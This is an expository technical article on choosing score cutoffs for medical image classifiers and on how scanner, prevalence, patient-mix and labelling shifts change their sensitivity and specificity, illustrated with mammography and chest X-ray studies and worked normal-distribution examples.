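# Setting decision cutoffs for clinical image classifiers on out-of-distribution images

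## From score to decision: what a cutoff does and which data set it

A clinical image classifier is a computer program that takes a medical image, such as a mammogram, a chest X-ray or a brain scan, and returns a score, a number that is higher when disease looks more likely. Clinics mostly make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to recall a woman for more tests after a mammogram. A cutoff (many papers say "threshold") turns the score into that decision. Images that score at or above the cutoff count as positive, and the rest count as negative.

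Someone has to choose the cutoff, usually from the classifier's scores on a sample of images with known diagnoses. The sample may come from the hospitals that supplied the training images, from the clinic that will use the classifier, or from elsewhere. A classifier can rank patients well in a new clinic but still miss disease or raise too many false alarms there because its cutoff was set on unsuitable images.

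### From mammogram to recall

In 2023 NHS Grampian, the public health service around Aberdeen in Scotland, ran a commercial program called Mia alongside its routine breast screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. A standard examination consists of four X-ray views, two of each breast. Mia computes one value between 0 and 1 from these views and recommends recall if the value exceeds the cutoff. The vendor supplies six preset cutoffs for different uses.

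Two human readers judged every mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's output. If Mia flagged a woman for recall and the readers had not, a panel of senior readers reviewed her case. With the cutoff in live use, the panel reviewed 1,345 of 10,889 women and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. De Vries and colleagues calculate that with a stricter preset cutoff, applied to the same model and mammograms, the panel would have reviewed 896 women, recalled 45 and found 10 of the 11 cancers.

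### Counting the outcomes

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic figures for the standard measures, from a test of Google's mammography system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The screening round detected cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women. With only those cancers counted as disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 94.1%. For 10,000 women, these rates give roughly the following counts.

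| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the cutoff | 73 | 585 | 658 |
| Below the cutoff | 7 | 9,335 | 9,342 |
| All | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who test positive, here 73 of 80. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative, here 9,335 of 9,920. Together they form the operating point. Prevalence is the share of patients with the disease, here 0.8%. The alert rate, which breast screeners call the recall rate, is the share of all images classified as positive, here 6.6%. The positive predictive value is the share of patients testing positive who have the disease, here 73 of 658, or 11%. The negative predictive value is the share of those testing negative who do not have the disease, here 99.9%.

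Predictive values and alert rates depend heavily on prevalence. If half of the 10,000 women had cancer and the operating point stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise from 11% to 94% and the alert rate from 6.6% to 49%. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is just as easy to misread, because a program that called every woman in the table healthy would be 99.2% accurate. *Cyst-X* (2025), a benchmark for judging the risk of pancreatic cysts on MRI, reports a model that reached 85.56% accuracy at one outside centre but found only 12.50% of the high-risk patients.

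Sensitivity also depends on which cases count as disease. When Kelly and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and included cancers found between screening rounds or at the next round, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%.

Unlike these measures, the AUC (area under the curve) can be calculated without choosing a cutoff. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it is the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one. For Google's system, this was 0.978 on the narrower definition of disease.

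### Which images do which job

Developers divide their images by purpose. They use training images to fit the model and validation images to make choices during development, such as when to stop training. They then use test images to estimate how well the finished model performs. Setting the cutoff is a separate task, and the images used for it are called the tuning sample.

The sample used to set a cutoff often serves another purpose too. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) took its cutoffs from the validation images. Rainio, Tamminen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of thresholds for a convolutional neural network classifying medical images*, took theirs from the training data. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, describe a stricter arrangement. Google chose the cutoff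 for each of two London centres using 10,000 cases from that centre, and the researchers removed every examination of those women before drawing the study sample. Separate data matter because a cutoff that looks best on one sample partly reflects chance features of that sample. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, warn that accuracy is often lower in new data, especially when the datasets are small.

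In medical statistics, "external validation" means evaluating a finished model on people from another place, period or setting. The term can mislead readers who expect "validation" to involve tuning.

"Out-of-distribution" needs similar care. It means drawn from a different distribution than some reference, so it says little until one names the reference. In what follows the reference is the development data (the training, validation and test images together) unless another is named. Distance from the development data is a different matter from distance to the deployment population, the patients whom the classifier will meet in use:

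- Mia's developers used no Grampian images to build the model, so Grampian was a new site for it. The cutoffs, however, came from earlier mammograms taken at the same screening service. That tuning sample lay outside the development data and close to the deployment population.
- A random slice of a public image collection matches a model trained on the rest of that collection. It may resemble no clinic at all. In each of the five collections that Rainio and colleagues used, half the images show disease.
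- For a live trial that began in late 2023, Kelly and colleagues first set the cutoffs on mammograms from about 2016. The screening services were the same, but the years were not.

A tuning sample can also consist of new patients without being out-of-distribution. One of the two London centres had already supplied training images for Google's system, so other women from that centre were new patients from a source already in the training data. For setting a cutoff, the tuning sample should resemble the deployment population, whether or not it resembles the training data. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, only a fully representative sample can yield a practically relevant cutoff in mammography.

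### Rules for choosing the cutoff

The simplest rule is to use a cutoff of 0.5. It needs no tuning sample, but it assumes that the score is a true probability of disease and that a missed case is as harmful as a false alarm.

A target-sensitivity rule starts from the share of disease that the clinic wants to catch. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* puts the cutoff at the 20th percentile of the diseased validation images' scores, so that 80% of those images score above it. Healthy images don't affect this choice, but they show how many false positives result from it. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, therefore recommends fixing the sensitivity first and then reporting, for example, the resulting specificity. A rule can also target specificity instead. *Cyst-X* used the lowest cutoff that kept validation specificity at 90% or more, a target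 near the bottom of the range of three radiologists' specificities.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to sensitivity targets such as finding at least 90% of cancers. They write that such a target, though it sounds reasonable, has no basis in decision theory because it can require very different cutoffs depending on prevalence and specificity.

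Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and the rule picks the cutoff that makes it largest. This requires labelled images from both diseased and healthy patients. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that this cutoff falls at the score where the density curves of the two groups have equal height. A patient with that score is as likely to be diseased as the average patient in the sample, so when the score is a probability of disease, Youden's cutoff equals the sample's prevalence.

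At a screening prevalence of 0.8%, Youden's rule in effect treats one missed cancer as being as bad as 124 false alarms, and at 50% it treats the two as equally bad, although nobody chose either ratio. The rule can also create a heavy workload. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) applied it to software that scores mammograms from 0 to 100. The resulting cutoff of 23 flagged 18.6% of 22,673 Swiss mammograms, whereas radiologists in the same screening programme had sent 6.3% to a consensus conference.

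Two rules similar to Youden's set the cutoff either where sensitivity and specificity are equal or at the point on the ROC curve nearest the corner where both are 100%. Like Youden's rule, they do not account for the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

The cost rule puts the consequences first. Suppose a patient has probability p of disease. Calling her positive risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Calling her negative risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C_FN. Positive is the cheaper call, or at least no dearer, when

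p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The principle of choosing the class with the lowest expected cost reached machine learning largely through Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the resulting cutoff is 0.5 only when the two misclassification costs are equal.

Wynants and colleagues work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant from ultrasound findings, a blood marker and a few other facts. The same arithmetic applies to image classifiers, though ADNEX is not one. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness, which is 95% for a missed cancer, 5% for unneeded surgery and 15% for a cancer found in time. Missing a cancer is therefore 80 points worse than finding it, and this difference is what C_FN has to mean in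 the short formula. The cutoff is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. At that cutoff the model had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 61%, compared with 76% and 90% at a cutoff of 50%.

It is hard to determine how harmful each type of error is. One can ask clinicians how many unnecessary operations they would accept for each cancer found, where nine corresponds to a cutoff of 10%. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced cutoffs from 5% to 40%. That range is wide, but it reflects disagreement about the value of the outcomes, which is what the choice of cutoff should depend on. The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. Without them, one can try every cutoff on labelled images and keep the one with the least total harm, but the result then depends on the prevalence in that sample.

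### The Turku comparison

Rainio and colleagues at the University of Turku tested several of these rules on five sets of medical images. For each set, they trained a separate neural network of the same type, chose the cutoffs on the training portion and applied them to held-out images from the same set. Average results for two of the rules, in per cent, were as follows.

| Images | Sensitivity / specificity at 0.5 | Sensitivity / specificity with Youden's rule |
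|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer, PET | 67.6 / 85.5 | 77.6 / 78.6 |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 54.3 / 84.3 | 72.8 / 70.4 |
| COVID-19, chest X-ray | 65.5 / 88.3 | 80.3 / 77.5 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 78.4 / 93.9 | 84.0 / 89.2 |
| Tuberculosis, chest X-ray | 50.1 / 81.8 | 73.6 / 65.0 |

The 0.5 default missed half the tuberculosis cases. The equal-sensitivity and nearest-corner rules gave results close to Youden's, and all three had higher average accuracy than the default, though only by 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points. Changing the rule mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Half the images in each set show disease, so Youden's cutoff would have been near 0.5 if the networks' outputs had been true probabilities. The gap between the columns suggests that the outputs were too low to use as probabilities.

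Rainio and colleagues also computed net benefit, the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false positives. They found the 0.5 default best on four of the five sets, but this is poor evidence for the default because at least one published value does not match that definition. With the weight they chose and half the images diseased, net benefit should equal accuracy minus one half. For the PET images at a cutoff of 0.5, that gives 0.266, but the published value is 0.291.

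Their preference for the three balanced rules is reasonable when false positives and false negatives matter equally and half the people tested have the disease, but neither condition holds in screening. Because the held-out images came from the same source as the training images, the comparison tested the rules only under stable conditions.

### Different jobs need different cutoffs

Which error does more harm depends on what happens after an alert or after no alert. When Mia acted as an extra reader in Grampian, each alert took up senior readers' time, but a patient whose cancer it missed was no worse off than before. de Vries and colleagues also simulated a form of triage in which Mia replaced the second reader whenever its output matched the first reader's decision not to recall. A cancer that both missed would then get no further review. The study's main workflow used a more sensitive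 cutoff for this triage than for the extra read.

When a classifier fully replaces the second reader, the number of disagreements that people must settle also matters. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the share of cases sent to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other, where any opinion in favour of recall already triggered arbitration. The rules for choosing the cutoff took arbitration into account along with sensitivity and specificity.

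Rule-out needs the lowest cutoff of all, because the program alone clears every image below it and nobody looks again. A high negative predictive value is weak reassurance here, since at a prevalence of 0.8%, clearing every woman without looking at her images would achieve 99.2%. Selecting women for a scarce extra test calls for a higher cutoff. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* set the cutoff at 90% specificity for choosing who should get an additional MRI, which flags about 10% of women, but for detecting cancer it set the cutoff to match the sensitivity of two radiologists.

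### Ranking, calibration and operating point

A good AUC means that patients with the disease usually score higher than patients without it. Probability calibration means that scores match observed frequencies, so about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.3 have the disease. The operating point is the sensitivity and specificity that a particular cutoff gives in a particular population. A classifier can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

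Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. It ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.91, but its calibration was worse, as there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. They point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC. However, no woman would then reach a 10% cutoff, so sensitivity would fall to zero. Conversely, a model that gave every woman a 49% risk would match the overall frequency of cancer in this group but could not distinguish women at higher risk from those at lower risk.

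Poor calibration matters most for the 0.5 default and the cost rule, which treat the score as a probability. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule puts the cutoff at 10%. When Van Calster and colleagues searched the data for the cutoff that minimised total harm at the same ratio, they got 6%, as one would expect from a model that underestimates risk. Rules that target a sensitivity or maximise Youden's index need only the order of the scores and a suitable tuning sample. Google's mammography score, for example, is not a perfectly calibrated probability, but its developers could still choose a cutoff for each screening service from that service's past cases.

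A model's sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cutoff can differ between groups of patients. At a cutoff of 10%, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 70% in the data that Wynants and colleagues analysed, compared with 95% and 64% among the 894 women.

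## How a shift in the data moves scores past a fixed cutoff

A locked cutoff is one that developers fix in advance and apply unchanged to new data. It keeps its sensitivity and specificity only if diseased and healthy images have the same score distributions as in the tuning sample. The two distributions are best treated separately, because different changes in the data affect them differently.

Suppose healthy and diseased scores follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are not probabilities and can be negative, like the raw outputs of many neural networks. A cutoff of 0.355 lies 1.645 standard deviations below the diseased mean, so 95% of diseased images score above it. About 64% of healthy images score below it, and the AUC is 0.92. Real scores are less regular, but in this example the effect of each change can be calculated.

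*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes five kinds of shift. The right-hand column below adds the usual effect of each on the scores.

| Kind of shift | What differs | Effect on the two distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Scanner, contrast, protocol | Both can move, narrow or widen |
| Prevalence | Share of patients with the disease | Both stay in place, but their relative sizes change |
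| Population | Age, sex, ethnicity, habits | Either can move |
| Manifestation | How the disease shows in the body | The diseased distribution moves |
| Annotation | Labelling policy, experience of the labellers | Some images switch from one distribution to the other |

A new hospital can bring several of these at once.

### New scanners and software

Suppose a clinic installs a new scanner that lowers every score by 0.8, but keeps the cutoff at 0.355. Sensitivity falls from 95% to 80%, and specificity rises from 64% to 88%. Among 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have the disease, missed cases rise from 25 to 100, while false alarms fall from about 3,430 to 1,180. Staff might welcome the change at first, because they would see far fewer alerts and it would take time to discover the missed cases. If the scanner raised every score by 0.8 instead, sensitivity would be 99% and specificity 33%.

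Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found that the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed with new mammography scanners and new tissue stains. It also changed abruptly when they sharpened one scanner's images to imitate an update to the manufacturer's processing software. Classifier developers usually don't control such updates, so a cutoff can stop working even though nobody has changed the classifier.

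A shift can also compress the scores into a narrower range. If every score in the example shrank to a tenth of its value, the AUC would still be 0.92, but only 6% of diseased images would reach the cutoff. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) reports a similar failure on 809 head CT slices, 242 of them with a lesion, at five settings of added noise. One of the two processing pathways gave no slice a score above 0.19, so a cutoff of 0.5 found no lesions, although the scores still ranked the slices usefully at some settings.

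Much lower cutoffs, chosen to keep sensitivity at or above 90% on validation images, had the opposite problem. On the test images, sensitivity was at least 97.9%, but specificity was between 0.5% and 37.4%. Weak ranking at some settings probably contributed to the low specificity. When scores fall within such a narrow range, even a tiny difference between two samples can also move many images across the cutoff.

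### Why the AUC stays the same

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a diseased image and a healthy one both lose 0.8, whichever scored higher before still scores higher. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1,

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the distance between the means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is 2 both before and after the change of scanner, and the formula contains no cutoff.

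The ROC curve stays the same too, but each cutoff now corresponds to a different point on it. The original operating point, 95% sensitivity and 64% specificity, now requires a cutoff of −0.445. Anyone who knew the size of the shift could lower the cutoff by 0.8 and restore the old performance.

Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) describe the general problem in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged, however far it moves or stretches them. A model can therefore have equally good AUCs on validation and test data even when the best cutoffs differ greatly. They warn that test results then overstate how useful the model will be, because a clinic has to fix its cutoff before applying the model to new patients.

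Roberts and colleagues suggest reporting four further measures alongside the AUC. Two of them estimate how well the ranking in a single dataset would withstand bias or noise in the scores. The other two compare datasets. One is the drift in sensitivity and specificity, averaged over all cutoffs, and the other is the distance that each group's scores have moved, which is 0.8 for both groups in the scanner example. Both comparisons require known diagnoses in the new data, so they suit a validation study better than a clinic that has just replaced its scanner.

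The AUC changes slightly when shifted and unshifted scores are pooled. If half of a clinic's images came from the old scanner and half from the new one, the pooled AUC would be about 0.91, even though no single cutoff would give both scanners the original operating point.

### When the disease becomes rarer or more common

In a pure prevalence shift, the proportions of diseased and healthy images change, but the images in each group look as they did before. The score distribution for each group therefore stays the same, and the cutoff of 0.355 still gives 95% sensitivity and 64% specificity. A clinic whose only requirement is 95% sensitivity can keep this cutoff.

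A clinic that uses the cost rule has to move it. Suppose a missed case costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The rule then counts a patient as positive once the probability of disease reaches 1/21, or about 4.8%. That threshold never changes, but the score at which a patient reaches it depends on the prevalence, π. By Bayes' rule, a score x is high enough when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) ≥ (1 − π) / (20π),

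where f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the diseased and healthy density curves. In the example the left side equals e^(2x − 2), so the best cutoff is

1 + ½ ln[(1 − π) / (20π)].

At a prevalence of 50%, the cutoff is about −0.50, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 31%. At 5%, it is 0.97, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 83%. If a clinic with 5% prevalence kept the cutoff of −0.50, it would miss 3 cases per 10,000 patients and raise about 6,560 false alarms. At 0.97, it would miss 76 cases and raise about 1,570 false alarms. If one miss counts as 20 false alarms, moving to the higher cutoff reduces the weighted total of errors by more than half. A cutoff chosen on a public collection in which half the images show disease can therefore be much too low for screening.

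*Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis, also recommends tailoring testing policies to the disease and population in each setting, and judging sensitivity and specificity in light of prevalence.

A shift that changes only prevalence is an idealisation. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in about a third of cases. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. If that trend held from 5% to 50% prevalence, specificity would drop by about 5 to 22 points in total. A likely reason is that clinics where the disease is common also see different patients.

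Prevalence shifts and acquisition shifts are also hard to distinguish using scores alone, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out. If half the patients in the worked example are diseased, the cutoff of 0.355 gives an alert rate of 66%. The new scanner would reduce this to 46%, but so would a fall in prevalence to 17%. The clinic should lower its cutoff by 0.8 if the cause is the new scanner. If prevalence has fallen instead, it should keep the cutoff to meet a sensitivity target or raise it to follow the cost rule. Methods that correct for prevalence without new labels must assume that nothing else has changed.

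### A different mix of patients

Milder disease usually produces lower scores. Suppose a screening service adopts a cutoff that developers set on patients with advanced disease, and diseased patients in screening score 1 on average instead of 2. Healthy patients score as before, so specificity stays at 64%, but sensitivity drops to 74%. Unlike the change of scanner, this reduces the AUC, from 0.92 to 0.76, because diseased scores have moved closer to healthy ones.

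*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, on the microscopic diagnosis of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, stresses that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients tested. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* uses simulated cholesterol measurements to show that the distribution of severity affects accuracy more than prevalence does. A sample of very sick and very healthy people can give accuracy close to 100%, while a sample with similar prevalence but mostly borderline cases gives much lower accuracy. Matching a tuning sample to a clinic's prevalence is therefore not enough if the sample leaves out the borderline cases.

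Selection can also distort the healthy group. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin images with biopsy results. Doctors order a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so these images include few clearly harmless lesions. A cutoff set on them would probably have lower specificity on those images than among ordinary patients.

A model can give one group of patients higher scores than another even when it ranks patients about equally well within each group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tested 117 chest X-ray models and found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either of two US hospitals. But among patients under 40 at one hospital, the median false positive rate was 28% for White patients and 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients, and the median sensitivity was 70% and 50%, respectively. Higher scores across a whole group would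 produce this pattern because they raise both rates. If the hospital began to see more patients from one group, its overall operating point would move without any change in the model or the images.

Ranking may have differed even though the test found no significant difference, because at that hospital it could typically detect only AUC differences above about 0.08. Within hospitals, however, AUC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, so a change in the age mix can affect ranking as well as the operating point.

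### A different definition of disease

Sensitivity can also fall without any change in the scores. Suppose a hospital uses a broader definition of the disease, and one in five of the images it labels as diseased scores like a healthy one. Measured sensitivity at the same cutoff drops from 95% to 83%, and the AUC drops to 0.84. In real data, the sensitivity of Google's mammography system was also much lower when cancers found later were counted.

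Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that labels are the main obstacle to moving chest X-ray models between hospitals. They trained networks on large public datasets and tested them on images from the other datasets. To keep poorly placed cutoffs from distorting the comparison, they rescaled the outputs for each test set so that the best cutoff was always 0.5. They give the example of a model whose best cutoff is 0.5 on one dataset and perhaps 0.8 on another, where a score of 0.79 should count as negative.

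Ranking carried over well for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs. For "infiltration", a loosely defined finding, the ranking was reversed between two of the datasets. Cohen and colleagues argue that a change in the images alone would be unlikely to let more than half of the findings transfer well and the rest so erratically. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a different scanner could also obscure small or faint findings more than large ones. Their evidence on the labels is stronger. When other readers relabelled images from the NIH ChestX-ray14 dataset, they generally agreed poorly with the original positive labels, especially for pneumonia.

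Cohen and colleagues therefore advise against retraining a model on a hospital's own data, because the model may only learn local labelling habits. The same objection applies to a cutoff set on local labels, and it is valid when those labels are wrong. But a clinic that has deliberately chosen a broader definition of disease needs a cutoff that fits that definition.

### When a new cutoff cannot restore performance

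The right-hand column below shows what remains after resetting the cutoff in the worked example to recover 95% sensitivity. The third row adds another kind of acquisition shift, in which noisy images make all scores more variable.

| Change | Sensitivity / specificity at 0.355 | AUC | Specificity after resetting to 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 64% | 0.92 | 64% |
| All scores 0.8 lower | 80% / 88% | 0.92 | 64% |
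| Standard deviations rise to 1.5 | 86% / 59% | 0.83 | 38% |
| Diseased mean falls to 1 | 74% / 64% | 0.76 | 26% |
| One in five "diseased" images scores like a healthy one | 83% / 64% | 0.84 | 24% |

If all scores fall by the same amount, a new cutoff restores the original sensitivity and specificity. If scores become more variable, the disease is milder or the label is broader, the scores of images with and without the disease overlap more, and no cutoff gives both 95% sensitivity and 64% specificity. Changing the cutoff can still give the least harmful compromise, but better performance requires a better model, images or labels. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method of realigning scores cannot recover lost AUC either.

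Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, give real examples of both outcomes. They trained seven types of neural network on each of four public chest X-ray datasets. They chose cutoffs that maximised F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, on validation images from the same source, then applied those cutoffs unchanged to the other three datasets. A ResNet101 network trained on ChestX-ray14 gave these averages over six labels.

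| Test images | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (same source) | 0.913 | 78.7% | 84.2% | 0.711 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.895 | 99.1% | 8.9% | 0.268 |
| CheXpert (Stanford, US) | 0.510 | 92.2% | 31.9% | 0.346 |

The locked cutoffs flagged far too many healthy images on both outside datasets. New cutoffs could recover most of the lost performance on PadChest, even though F1 was worse there, because the network still ranked those images almost as well as images from its own dataset. On CheXpert, its ranking was close to random, so no cutoff would make it useful.

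Rafferty and Rajan conclude that moving between datasets harms calibration more than ranking, but in their results ranking was also badly harmed. The AUC was below 0.60 in 44 of the 84 combinations of network and outside dataset, and 0.80 or higher in only 15.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) reports better ranking for a DenseNet-121 network that was also trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on CheXpert images. Its average AUC over eight shared findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but its cutoffs transferred much less well. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, sensitivity dropped from 42.4% to 0.8% (1 of 121 cases), although the AUC was still 0.83. A change in prevalence alone would leave sensitivity unchanged, so the drop cannot be explained just by oedema being several times as common in the CheXpert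 images. The scores of diseased images must have fallen relative to the cutoff, or the label must have covered different cases.

The two studies disagree about ranking for the same pair of hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues used labels agreed on by several radiologists, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software extracted from written reports. When two radiologists checked 120 CheXpert images for Rafferty and Rajan, each agreed with only about half the labels. But poor labels can hardly explain the whole disagreement, because networks trained on CheXpert reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.85 against those same labels. Differences in how each dataset's publishers processed the images may also have contributed. Rafferty and Rajan trained another network to recognise which of the four datasets an image came from, and it was almost always right. The AUCs near 0.5 in their tests may therefore partly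 reflect how the public datasets were prepared, and a hospital that runs a classifier on its own scans might not see the same loss of ranking.

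## Setting the cutoff on images from outside the model's own data

Developers who expect scores to shift can set the cutoff on images from outside the development data, such as a public collection or a partner hospital's archive. If the model's scores on these images resemble its scores in the clinic, the cutoff works better than one set on the model's own data. But outside images can also differ from the clinic's images in their own ways, which can make the cutoff worse.

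### Three distributions and a bound

The argument involves three groups of images: the development data, the tuning sample and the deployment population. Let G(x) be the share of diseased patients who score below x in the population behind the tuning sample, and let F(x) be the same share in the deployment population. To reach a sensitivity of 95%, a developer chooses the cutoff t so that G(t) is 5%. The sensitivity in use is then

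1 − F(t),

which differs from the target by G(t) − F(t). The development data do not appear in this expression. They shaped the model, but once the model is finished, the error depends only on how the other two groups score.

Nobody knows F(t) before deployment, but the error at t cannot exceed the largest gap between the two curves at any score:

|sensitivity in use − target| ≤ max |F(x) − G(x)|.

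Statisticians call this largest gap the Kolmogorov distance. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the same inequality to conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on past cases to build a range likely to contain the right answer for a new one.

Likewise, specificity in use differs from specificity in the tuning population by at most the largest gap between the two distributions of healthy scores. This gap can be large even when the gap for diseased images is small, as Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*. They trained classifiers on BRACS, a public collection of breast tissue slides, and chose cutoffs that caught at least 94% of slides with atypical cells or cancer. The cutoffs kept their sensitivity on slides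 from a hospital in Granada and from HISTAI, a public archive from another country. But benign slides scored closer to diseased ones than they had in BRACS, and specificity fell from about 50% to between 0% and 7% in Granada and to 22% in HISTAI. Setting a cutoff to meet a sensitivity target does not prevent this, because sensitivity depends only on diseased images.

The bound is often loose because the largest gap tends to lie in the middle of the distribution, whereas a cutoff for 95% sensitivity lies in the lower tail. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.3 apart, the largest gap is 12 percentage points, but the error in sensitivity is only 2 to 4 points, depending on the direction of the shift. Xu and colleagues criticise another common measure of distance because it also ignores where two distributions differ. A clinic would also need its own labelled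 images to calculate the gap, and with those it could set the cutoff directly. In practice, scores in the tuning sample should be distributed like those of the clinic's patients near the cutoff, and this needs checking for both diseased and healthy images.

So far G has been the whole population behind the tuning sample, but a developer has only a limited number of images from it. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, analyse the error that this adds. Suppose the cutoff is the k-th lowest of n diseased scores. If new diseased images come from the same continuous distribution, each has a chance of

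1 − k / (n + 1)

of reaching the cutoff, whatever the distribution's shape. If they come from a different one, the chance can change by no more than a distance closely related to the gap above. A target of 95% therefore needs at least 19 diseased images, with the lowest score as the cutoff.

That formula gives an average over all the tuning samples a developer might have drawn. The fifth-lowest of 100 diseased scores gives 95% sensitivity on average, but one sample in 20 would give less than 90% or more than 98%. A cruder guarantee covers every cutoff at once. With 95% confidence, the curve for a sample of 100 diseased images lies within 13.6 percentage points of the true curve G at every score, and the curve for 1,000 images lies within 4.3 points. Adding this sampling error to the largest gap between F and G bounds the total error. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the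 gap.

### When an outside sample helps

The worked example, where the development data give a cutoff of 0.355 for 95% sensitivity, shows both outcomes. Suppose the outside hospital and the clinic each shift all scores up or down by a fixed amount, and the developer sets the cutoff for 95% sensitivity on the outside images.

| Shift at the outside hospital | Shift at the clinic | Sensitivity / specificity with the outside cutoff | Sensitivity / specificity with the development cutoff |
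|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 97% / 52% | 87% / 80% |
| −0.8 | +0.3 | 99.7% / 23% | 97% / 52% |
| +0.8 | None | 80% / 88% | 95% / 64% |

In the top row, the right cutoff for the clinic would be −0.145. The outside cutoff of −0.445 is 0.3 too low, which is closer than the development cutoff, which is 0.5 too high. In the middle row, the clinic's scores have moved the other way, so the outside cutoff is 1.1 too low and raises false alarms for 77% of healthy patients. In the bottom row, the clinic matches the development data exactly, and the developer would have done best to keep the development cutoff. Using the outside sample raises the share of missed cases from 5% to 20%.

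When all scores move together like this, an outside sample places the cutoff closer to the right value than the development data does only if its scores shift in the same direction as the clinic's and by less than twice as much. A developer therefore needs some reason to expect that the clinic will differ from the development data in the same way as the outside hospital, for instance because both use the same make of scanner.

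Setting the cutoff on images from an outside hospital with unusually low scores tends to cause false alarms, while using a hospital with unusually high scores tends to cause missed disease, which takes longer to discover.

A cutoff tuned on better data can come closer to the target sensitivity and still be worse for patients if the target is badly chosen. With 500 diseased patients among 10,000, the outside cutoff in the top row misses 13 cases and raises about 4,540 false alarms, while the development cutoff misses 63 and raises about 1,860. Each extra case found therefore adds more than 50 false alarms. If a missed case is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the development cutoff does less harm, even though its sensitivity is well below the 95% target.

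### Whether one outside hospital resembles another

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they choose between versions of a model. *OoD-Bench* (2021) describes one option, which is to pick the version that does best on a validation set that matches neither the training data nor the test data. This assumes that a model that generalises well to one unfamiliar source will also generalise well to another.

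The evidence for that assumption is mixed. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks with real shifts between sources, found that models chosen on outside images did as well as or better on the test source than models chosen on images like the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite on DomainBed, another set of benchmarks. *WILDS* suggests that the number of sources might explain the disagreement, since DomainBed has fewer of them and they can be as different as cartoons and photographs. A hospital group with two or three sites may be closer to DomainBed in its number of sources.

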